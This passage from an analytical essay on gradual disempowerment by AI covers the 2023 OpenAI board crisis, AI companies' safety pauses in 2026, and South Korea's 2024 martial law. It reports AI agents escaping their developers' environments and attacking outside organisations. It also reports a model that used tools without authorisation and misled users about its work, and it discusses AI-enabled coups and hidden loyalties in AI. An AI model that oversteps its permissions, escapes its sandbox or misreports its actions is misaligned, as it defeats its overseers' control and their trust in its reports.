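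The decision on a rehearing matters a good deal to anyone thinking of refusing next. If the full court overturns the designation, a company that refuses a military use will mostly risk losing the contract, which Anthropic could easily afford. If the ruling stands, the company will have to consider whether its other customers do business with the Pentagon and would drop its products to keep that business.

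## The people at the top: OpenAI's board in 2023 and the pauses of 2026

The Pentagon could replace Google and Anthropic because other companies were willing to supply it. If the heads of all the leading AI companies had refused together, it would have had no other supplier. These executives, and the politicians who could regulate them, control far more than a single post or contract, and they are few enough to meet in one room. They may have a better chance than anyone else of preventing gradual disempowerment.

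In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used the strongest power they had and dismissed the company's chief executive. He was back within five days. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release. These pauses show that leaders can stop some things, though they mostly stopped the development of new models rather than the use of existing ones.

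### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, doubts that gradual disempowerment could reach everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he asks why the "dozens of people" who control the main states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost power themselves. He assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Each leader could then ask a truthful AI assistant where events were heading. If they learned that disaster was coming, they would have strong reasons to make a deal, and there would be few people to persuade.

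Davidson guesses that a future in which all people lose power even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks preparing for it is less urgent, because people may notice a coup too late to resist it, whereas a slow loss of influence would give them years to study the problem with help from powerful AI.

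Even if he is right, most people have little reason to feel reassured, because leaders who coordinate to save their own positions might not protect those of insurance reviewers, programmers or anyone else. Davidson finds the hypothesis much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while a few owners and officials kept theirs, without those few having planned it.

### Whether leaders are really in charge

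Kulveit replied that Davidson had misunderstood how large institutions work, because the person nominally in charge is often "more a servant of the entity" than its master. His example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how much it collects or what happens to it. Kulveit expects institutions to make their AI systems serve institutional interests. Officials might end up approving whatever a government's AI proposed if it served the state in general. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving from a republic towards a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to fight.

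Davidson asked why office-holders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that English kings had not lost their power quietly: Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown. That is a good objection to the example. The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power attached to it, but not that rulers tend to lose power without noticing.

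A co-author of Kulveit's suggested that leaders might see the loss coming and accept it. Someone might settle for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI system would take full control of their domain. Anyone who refused would have to compete with people who had accepted, so they too would need to put short-term power first. The co-author added that even leaders who wanted to cooperate might have no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Two countries could agree that an arms race was ruinous but each insist that the other give up more.

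Davidson replied that a leader with properly aligned AI could hand power to a system that represented their interests. The co-author was less optimistic, partly because the safest systems might perform much worse than others. Competition could then stop companies from using a solution they already had.

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that good advice from AI is the biggest reason for hope. But he doubts it will be enough, because people can fail to prevent a disaster they all see coming, as they have with world wars. Governments might also keep the most loyal systems for themselves and give citizens versions that refuse to help organise effective opposition.

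In written replies to other critics, Duvenaud says he is unsure, and that his view depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or they might compete to make binding threats, leaving less room for compromise. No experiment has settled this, and today's leaders offer only indirect evidence because they have human advisers and much weaker AI.

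Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view. Hundreds of people might have to coordinate, counting senior researchers, officials and company owners. They might not expect to die, which would weaken their selfish reasons to act. Some would adopt beliefs that justified what they were already doing, such as the idea that AI deserves to inherit the future. Companies might stop offering truthful AI on subjects that made them look bad. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes on that scale were unlikely.

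### What would hold an agreement together

Davidson describes the leaders' situation as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in a single round by cheating, but both can do better over many rounds by cooperating. Suppose two AI companies decide every month whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gains 3 points that month. If both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing.

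Now suppose each company promises to race forever if it catches the other cheating. Let δ be the value a company puts on next month's points compared with this month's, and k the number of months before its rival discovers a breach. A cheat gains 5 points a month for k months and 1 point a month after that, while an honest company gains 3 throughout. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating if:

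δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The agreement can survive if a breach is discovered within six months when δ is 0.9, but only if it is discovered within one month when δ is 0.7. A company might have a δ that low if it believed that the first to build a certain system would win outright, because the later months in which its rival could punish it might never come.

Davidson is therefore right that repeated dealings can support cooperation, but only if the parties can check on one another quickly enough. Arguing against his own view, he gives an example of how such checking might fail. One country's AI cannot verify that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, but the second country refuses the inspection because it fears the first will steal them.

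An agreement is also harder to reach when more people must consent. If it needs the consent of five leaders and each is independently 95% likely to give it, they all agree 77% of the time. With twenty leaders, this falls to 36%. Whistleblowing has better odds, because any one of twenty people can reveal a secret. In practice, however, leaders influence one another, and a government could bind several at once.

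The game also treats each company as a single player that does what its leaders decide. OpenAI's directors had reason to doubt this assumption in November 2023, when they fired Sam Altman as chief executive, most employees threatened to quit, and he was reinstated within days.

### OpenAI, 17–22 November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the company that built ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to the charity's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no board seat even though it had committed about $13 billion. A majority of the six directors could remove the chief executive without asking anyone else, a formal veto so strong that few overseers in any industry had its equal.

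On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

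The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She was soon working to bring Altman back, and on Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff wrote to the board that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. According to press reports that week, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

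Late on Tuesday in California, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. The old board had kept Altman out of his job for less than five days, and ChatGPT remained available throughout. But the settlement included an independent investigation, and Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

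### What the directors were trying to do

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their powers after a breakdown of trust. They had not dismissed Altman over the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

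Toner gave her account that May on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events.

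In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence had come from Murati, and he had not checked parts of it with the people concerned. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

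OpenAI's directors had lost confidence in an executive, partly because they could not rely on what he told them. They were not trying to stop a particular model, so the episode is a poor test of whether leaders would heed a warning about AI. It is a better test of Kulveit's claim that formal authority may not translate into power.

### How much was bad execution

The directors made several mistakes that better preparation could have prevented. They had a long memo full of evidence and showed the staff none of it. They appointed an interim chief executive without making sure she would support them, and they gave the company's biggest investor no time to prepare. Employees deciding on Monday whether to sign the letter had heard Altman's friends praise him but almost nothing from the directors who dismissed him. Each new signature also made it safer to sign and more awkward to hold out.

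Other obstacles would have remained. Employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, was offering to hire all the staff. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't stop him from continuing the work elsewhere with most of the same colleagues.

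Better preparation might have split the staff. Murati and Sutskever had supplied much of the case against Altman before they asked for him back, and others might have shared their concerns if they had seen the evidence. But Microsoft's offer would still have stood. A board that wanted to halt profitable work, rather than change who led it, would have faced at least as much opposition. The directors probably lost so quickly because they acted secretly and in haste, but they would have struggled anyway because of the money and Microsoft's offer.

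The board's defeat partly supports Kulveit's claim, because the people formally in charge could not make the organisation follow them. But the staff were not really serving the institution, since they were threatening to leave it for another one. They followed a person and, to some extent, their own financial interests.

The directors had explicit control through their vote, but the staff had implicit control and prevailed, because OpenAI could not function without its engineers. If AI systems had been able to do the engineers' work, the staff's threat to leave would have had little effect. With such systems, a future board could find it easier to dismiss a chief executive. But a chief executive could also ignore employees who objected to a weapons contract or a dangerous product, which Google's managers could not safely do in 2018.

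Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a comparable reversal in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the 12th as the board reportedly prepared to remove him over a scandal that raised national security concerns. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he resigned. Lau and colleagues report that on the 17th the board said it did not intend to bring him back. It had reinstated him by the 23rd, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Here too, a board with clear legal authority gave way within two weeks to people who had no vote on the decision, although the dispute was not about slowing AI.

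### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The pauses of 2026 are better evidence for Davidson's view. They followed a series of incidents in which AI agents left the environments their developers had set up, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training aimed at release, specifically reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, reported that the pause lasted two weeks and followed the discovery of safety risks in the company's next model, Astra. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

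The next pause was broader but probably shorter. A research model inside OpenAI exploited a faulty configuration and briefly gained limited access to the internet. By 25 September, the company had said it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. According to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after blocking internet access while its frontier models trained. UA.News dates the breach to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gave 20 September. If the later date is right, the pause lasted at most eleven days.

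OpenAI restarted before it had found every weakness. On 23 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, said they had identified several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then OpenAI was running a campaign to find such flaws, and it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The discovery also reflects well on OpenAI, because outside testers can find problems only if a company lets them look. But it suggests that the company decided when to resume without knowing how well the new safeguards worked.

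In late September, OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model did not stay within its limits and permissions reliably enough. In one test, it tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation. It was also more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

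The fault arose partly because OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle, which customers want from an agent. The company withheld only this version, and Origo notes that OpenAI may train later models from the same base.

Anthropic paused only some of its work. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. On 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

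| Company and date | What it stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Existing products, followed by the release of GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, September | Other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools | At most eleven days, if the breach was on 20 September | Apparently, products already on sale |
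| OpenAI, October | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely for that version | GPT-6 Astra, and possibly further training from the same base |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Other work and the release of new models |

The two pauses, of two weeks and eleven days, total 25 days, or about 7% of a year. Neither stopped all of OpenAI's work, so they probably delayed its progress by less than that. There is also no sign that the company lost its place in the market as a result. The argument that competition penalizes companies for restraint is therefore too strong if it means that a leading company cannot stop for even two weeks without losing its place.

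These decisions held when the board's did not because the people who made them were running the company and could point to an attack or a failed test that the staff already knew about. They also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into other companies exposes its maker to lawsuits and investigations, and a model that misreports its work is a bad product. In those circumstances, a chief executive can order a safety pause without sacrificing much.

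### Calls to slow the whole industry

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace and promised to match that commitment. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

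This is close to what Davidson had in mind. A handful of people who control the leading companies discussed the danger in public, and three of them agreed within days. But the promise Altman matched was about evaluators, who can report what they find but have no power to slow a company down. The step that would have required everyone to show restraint was still a proposal. Companies that agree to limit what they produce may also break competition law, so they might need a government's permission even if they trusted one another.

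Staff had joined in too, and more than 1,100 people had signed an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, when it launched. Such a letter makes it harder to dismiss concern about speed as the view of a few people who resign, and executives who want to slow down can use it to show that they would have support inside their companies. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff put pressure on the board by threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. A collective appeal for the industry to slow down is harder to enforce, because employees who leave one racing company will mostly find jobs at others.

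President Trump showed little interest in imposing a slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might still find that a company had broken its own rules, which would give directors and journalists specific evidence to act on.

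Anthropic had already weakened its own commitment to pause. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

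One reasonable argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will build the most powerful systems, and the world may be no safer. But at most one company can be well ahead of all the others, and in a close race none is, so a condition like this fails when companies most need it. If every developer adopted it, all of them could believe that a pause was necessary without any of them being obliged to begin one.

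A better condition would commit each company to pause if the others did, with outsiders checking that they had. In the two-company game, such a promise can hold if the checks are fast enough. Amodei's second and third steps would move toward this arrangement, but they depend on competitors and governments that Anthropic does not control. Anthropic's partial pause that summer shows that a company may stop some work without a binding pledge. Relying on voluntary pauses is risky, though, because the same executives decide whether the danger is serious enough, and they can change their minds.

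### What went on spreading

None of the pauses appears to have stopped companies and government offices from using the AI they already had. According to UA.News, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use in October, which suggests that paying customers had kept access to its products. Medicare's contractors could still use AI to review requests for care, and the Pentagon could still use it on classified systems. At Alder, the imaginary pump maker, the purchasing agent would have placed its four hundred orders a day throughout September, and the directors would have noticed no change.

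In August, while pausing some of its riskier training, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. This change matters more for gradual disempowerment than the pause does, because it moved approval of an agent's actions from people to a classifier in many programmers' everyday work.

Of these decisions, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to affecting gradual disempowerment. If OpenAI had released the model, some firms would have given it tasks that people were still doing, and it might have misled them about the results. OpenAI prevents this for as long as it keeps the model off the market. A successor that stays within its permissions and reports honestly would be safer, but it would also give firms fewer reasons to keep people involved. Fixing the faults that caused the delay could therefore lead firms to replace human work faster.

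Davidson could reply that leaders haven't acted against gradual disempowerment because it has hardly begun, and that they will respond when the evidence is stronger. Events in 2026 partly support this. Within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face, two companies had paused training and one had cancelled a release. In an exit poll at November's midterm elections, cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Members of both parties in the House of Representatives have since formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or someone compromises them.

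But these responses followed visible incidents. The caucus could summon its contacts the morning after an attack, but if a company slowly stopped training managers, no single event would prompt a response. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has proposed giving the government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. That would give the government a real way to stop dangerous models, but it would not apply to a safe and reliable model that did most of a town council's work.

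Waiting for a crisis may be a mistake, because Duvenaud doesn't expect the process to remain gradual. He told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is a slow weakening of people's ties to the state, perhaps until AI runs much of the military, and then something faster, such as a coup. By then, the officials and executives in Davidson's small group might have their clear warning, but their organisations might no longer need their consent.

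## Soldiers who did not carry out orders: South Korea in 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the parliament, the National Assembly. Some officers delayed, questioned or ignored their orders. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within six hours. A few people had to delay the operation until legislators voted, rather than change a market or an industry. Individual resistance has the best chance at this kind of task.

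### The decree and the vote

Yoon announced martial law on television at 22:27, claiming that the opposition parties harboured "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea. A military decree then banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. But under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members can demand an end to martial law, and the president must comply. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to keep legislators out of the chamber or remove them from it.

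The Constitutional Court's verdict, translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), sets out Yoon's orders. He had his defence minister send troops, some of whom came by helicopter and broke windows to get into the National Assembly. He telephoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. Yoon also told the commander of the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag people out. Meanwhile, the head of military counterintelligence was trying to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders, in case the government decided to arrest them.

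Some legislators climbed over the Assembly's walls. Citizens hurried there and helped legislators and staff barricade the entrances against the soldiers, according to *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026). At 01:02, two hours and 35 minutes after the announcement, the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law. The cabinet lifted it before dawn.

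The vote might not have settled the matter. According to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*, a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952.

### Officers who held back

The helicopters arrived late because they needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace, and he refused it three times. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts that he turned down the first request at 22:46 because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, and they reached the Assembly at 23:40. Based on those times, the first soldiers had 82 minutes there before the vote, about a third less than the 122 they would have had without the delay.

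Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, describes several other officials who held back.

| Who | What superiors wanted | Response | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, airspace control | Clearance for helicopters to cross Seoul | Refused three times | The helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other counterintelligence lawyers | A search of the election commission's servers | Objected that it would be unconstitutional | Troops still entered the commission and filmed its computer systems |
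| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the army's 1st Corps | A joint operations room with the police | Advised that the order was illegal | The corps sent no troops, although others did |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help with arresting politicians | Did not give it | Nobody arrested the politicians |
| Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, special forces | The removal of legislators and dispersal of citizens | Responded passively | The legislators stayed and voted |

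The table shows what followed each response, which the response may not have caused. The lawyers could only advise, so Ryu's objection worked because her commanders acted on it. The airspace colonel had more direct power, since the helicopters could not enter without permission, but the flight eventually went ahead.

The president's role is disputed. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon told him over a secure phone to drag out the people inside (The Korea Times, 2025). Yoon denied this before the Constitutional Court (JURIST, *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers*, 2025). The former defence minister said he had told commanders to bring out *yowon* (personnel), which sounds much like *uiwon* (legislators). The court accepted that Yoon had given the order.

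Kwak himself was not one of the soldiers who refused. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak passed the order on to him between 00:50 and 01:00, at most twelve minutes before the vote, and told him that troops could cut off the electricity if necessary.

Some people obeyed one order and ignored another. Won credits the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, with not cooperating when Yoon wanted him to arrest legislators. Yet the Constitutional Court removed Cho from office in December 2025 because he had "actively disrupted" the Assembly's work by sending police to block it, according to Newsday (2025).

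### The colonel at the bridge

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became the best known of the officers who did not carry out their orders. He testified that his superior had ordered him to pull legislators out of the Assembly building, and that he had told the troops following behind to wait and not cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to it. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025. Eleven months later, a special prosecutor charged him with playing an important part in the insurrection.

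The dispute is largely about when Cho told his troops to wait. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *서강대교 넘지 말라"했던 '무죄' 조성현···종합특검선 "불법계엄 알고도 국회에 병력" 기소*, investigators found that at about 01:04 Cho told a major who had reached the bridge that everyone inside the Assembly had to come out. About twenty minutes later, he told the major that something seemed wrong and the unit should wait nearby. If those times are right, his famous order to wait came after the vote and cannot have helped it pass. It may still have prevented a clash while Yoon was deciding whether to accept the result.

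An earlier special prosecutor investigated the same night and decided not to charge Cho, concluding that he had responded passively and then refused, which had helped to end martial law early. Cho's lawyers say he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept his troops back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. At the first hearing on 12 November 2026, the judges asked why, in that case, he thought citizens were blocking the soldiers' way (SBS's *'서강대교 회군' 조성현 사건 재판부 "국회 통제 왜 한다 생각했나"*). Cho denies telling anyone to drag people out, and the court has not yet ruled.

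His case is a reason to be careful with the other officers' accounts. Most of the evidence about their motives comes from what they said after martial law had failed, when it helped to have been reluctant. If Yoon had won, some of them might have stressed how quickly they had obeyed.

### Who stopped it

In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court said that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. This seems right. Slow soldiers would have achieved little if legislators had stayed at home, because only the Assembly could lawfully demand an end to martial law. The legislators might never have reached the chamber if the troops had come earlier or used more force.

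Yoon's plan was also poor. Financial News (2026) reported that the judges who sentenced him noted that he had not prepared it very precisely, had tried to limit physical force, and had sent hardly any soldiers with live ammunition. A more ruthless president might have succeeded despite the same officers.

He may, however, have tried to choose his commanders in advance. According to Financial News, prosecutors allege that military counterintelligence screened generals between March and September 2024 and that its commander blocked the promotion of those who opposed martial law. If so, someone had dealt with the risk that generals would refuse orders but had overlooked the same risk among colonels.

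Officials' rank was a poor guide to what they could stop. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, learned of the plan to declare martial law before the public did, and prosecutors argued that he should have insisted on a proper cabinet debate. The Supreme Court found that Yoon was in control and that even a real debate could hardly have prevented martial law (이, *계엄 못 막았나 안 막았나…'내란 부작위' 법원 판단 보니*, 2026). It overturned Han's 15-year sentence on 19 November 2026 (AFP, *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, 2026). South Korean courts punish people for failing to act only if they had a legal duty, controlled the situation and could easily have prevented the harm. By the last two conditions, a colonel who could ground helicopters had more power that night than the prime minister.

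The officers gained time, and others then made the result last. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025. In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

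Yoon is also serving a seven-year sentence, which became final in July, for offences that included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate and using his security staff to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)). On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced his sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

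### A false alarm in 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is probably the most famous example of one person preventing a disaster. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a centre near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites, when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and might be faulty. He later said he had been far from certain, but he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

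Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it. Popular accounts sometimes say he refused to launch a nuclear strike, but nobody ordered him to launch one and he had no authority to do so. If he had reported the attack as real, more senior people would have had to decide what to do, and they might have waited for confirmation from ground radar. His judgment was important because he controlled what they believed for a few minutes at a time of great tension between the two countries, but nobody can know whether it prevented a war.

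Petrov thought it mattered who was on duty. He said his colleagues were professional soldiers with a habit of obeying orders, whereas he had a civilian education.

### What the two nights had in common

Petrov and the airspace colonel each faced a single event that would soon be over. The colonel's refusal scores low in the formula for expected delay because someone got around it within 40 minutes, but that was a large part of the roughly two and a half hours the Assembly needed to meet and vote. The same delay would have made no difference to Robodebt, which ran for more than four years.

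Petrov and the colonel also each controlled a necessary step, since Petrov's superiors depended on his report and the helicopters needed the colonel's clearance. A soldier at the back of a crowd of hundreds had much less power on his own, so the restraint of the troops at the Assembly counts as a collective achievement.

Both men also had discretion. Petrov's post required him to assess the warning, and the colonel could ask for a reason before he approved a flight. Neither had to break a rule openly, which makes refusal easier. An officer who says a form is incomplete takes a smaller risk than one who accuses the president of a crime.

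The danger was easier to recognise in South Korea than it was for Petrov, who had to infer from the small number of missiles reported that the warning was wrong. An order to drag legislators out of a parliament is about as plainly unlawful as an order can be, but even then an officer might have heard only that there was an emergency at the Assembly.

Finally, there was no time to replace soldiers who did not carry out orders. Yoon could have dismissed a reluctant colonel the next morning, but by then his attempt to impose martial law had failed. Google's staff and Anthropic, by contrast, gave the Pentagon months to find other suppliers.

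### When one refusal leads to others

Most soldiers don't hold a chokepoint, so their refusals matter only if there are enough of them. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this can happen in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to soldiers deciding whether to disobey.

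Suppose 100 soldiers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The soldier with a threshold of 0 refuses without waiting for anyone. That refusal leads the soldier with a threshold of 1 to refuse, those two refusals lead the soldier with a threshold of 2 to refuse, and the pattern continues until all 100 have refused.

If the soldier with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first soldier would still refuse, but everyone else would need at least two examples, so no one would follow. The two units differ by only one point in one soldier's threshold, but a general who compared them would probably conclude that the first was mutinous and the second was loyal except for one troublemaker.

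Let F(n) be the number of soldiers whose threshold is n or lower. If n soldiers have refused so far, F(n) will have refused at the next step, so refusals stop spreading when F(n) = n. In the first unit, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3 and so on up to 100. In the second, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1.

The first soldier is equally brave in both units, so courage alone doesn't decide how much a refusal achieves. In the second unit, if any one of the other 99 soldiers refused regardless of how many others had, there would be two refusers, and the rest would follow. Even the soldier who would normally have waited for 99 others could set this off. An individual therefore matters most when a group is almost ready to act and one more person would be enough to start it.

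People seldom know whether they are in such a group, because thresholds are invisible until someone acts. The model also assumes that people can see one another refuse, so it explains the citizens outside the Assembly, who could watch the crowd grow on live television, better than it explains the officers. Most of the officers on Won's list worked in different places, and there is little sign that they knew of one another's refusals. The seven counterintelligence lawyers who objected together may be an exception.

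A government that can find and remove the few soldiers who would refuse first doesn't need to make the rest more obedient. In the original unit, transferring the soldier with a threshold of 0 would prevent all 100 refusals.

### An army that needs fewer people

AI could give a government a surer way to enforce its orders than relying on soldiers. The need for soldiers' obedience is a form of implicit control, and Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways it restrains a government. First, a government cannot treat its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Second, soldiers, police and intelligence officers can refuse particular orders, individually or as organisations. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both restraints, and add that AI surveillance could help a state predict and break up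 protests before they put it under pressure. On 3 December, such surveillance might have helped the government stop citizens and legislators on their way to the Assembly.

Tom Davidson, who doubts that gradual disempowerment would reach everyone, takes this danger more seriously. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. They worry most about three risks. A head of state might deploy military AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at, say, strategy or hacking.

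In the threshold model, automation would make a refusal less effective. Suppose machines that always obey replace 90 of the 100 soldiers, and the ten who remain have thresholds of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. One soldier refuses and nobody follows, because the next will refuse only after ten others have. If the soldiers respond instead to the percentage of their human colleagues who have refused, the refusals could still spread to all ten, but the 90 machines would still carry out the orders.

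No army is close to this. Machines also need people to maintain, supply and program them, and those people could refuse. But there would be fewer of them than there are soldiers today, so it would be easier to choose them for their loyalty.

A harder objection is that human discretion can also do harm. *Court rules Dec. 3 martial law was insurrection* (The Dong-Ilbo, 2026) reports that the first South Korean court to call Yoon's decree an insurrection described it as one "from above" and contrasted it with the coup of December 1979, an insurrection from below. In 1979 officers used troops to take control of the army without the president's approval. They could not have used machines that obeyed only the lawful chain of command. An army of such machines would protect a government from its generals, but it would give the public less protection from the government than soldiers who can refuse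 orders.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

One answer is to build AI systems that put the law above their owner's orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter warn of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever uses them and will break the law on request. They propose that developers design AI agents to refuse such requests, and that the law place duties directly on the agents, without treating them as people with rights. They consider this especially important for agents that do government work.

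Such a system could be better than a human army in one respect. If a thousand machines ran the same well-designed model, all of them would refuse to clear the Assembly, and a president could not find a more willing unit. The threat of a court martial would not deter them, and none would wait to see what the others did.

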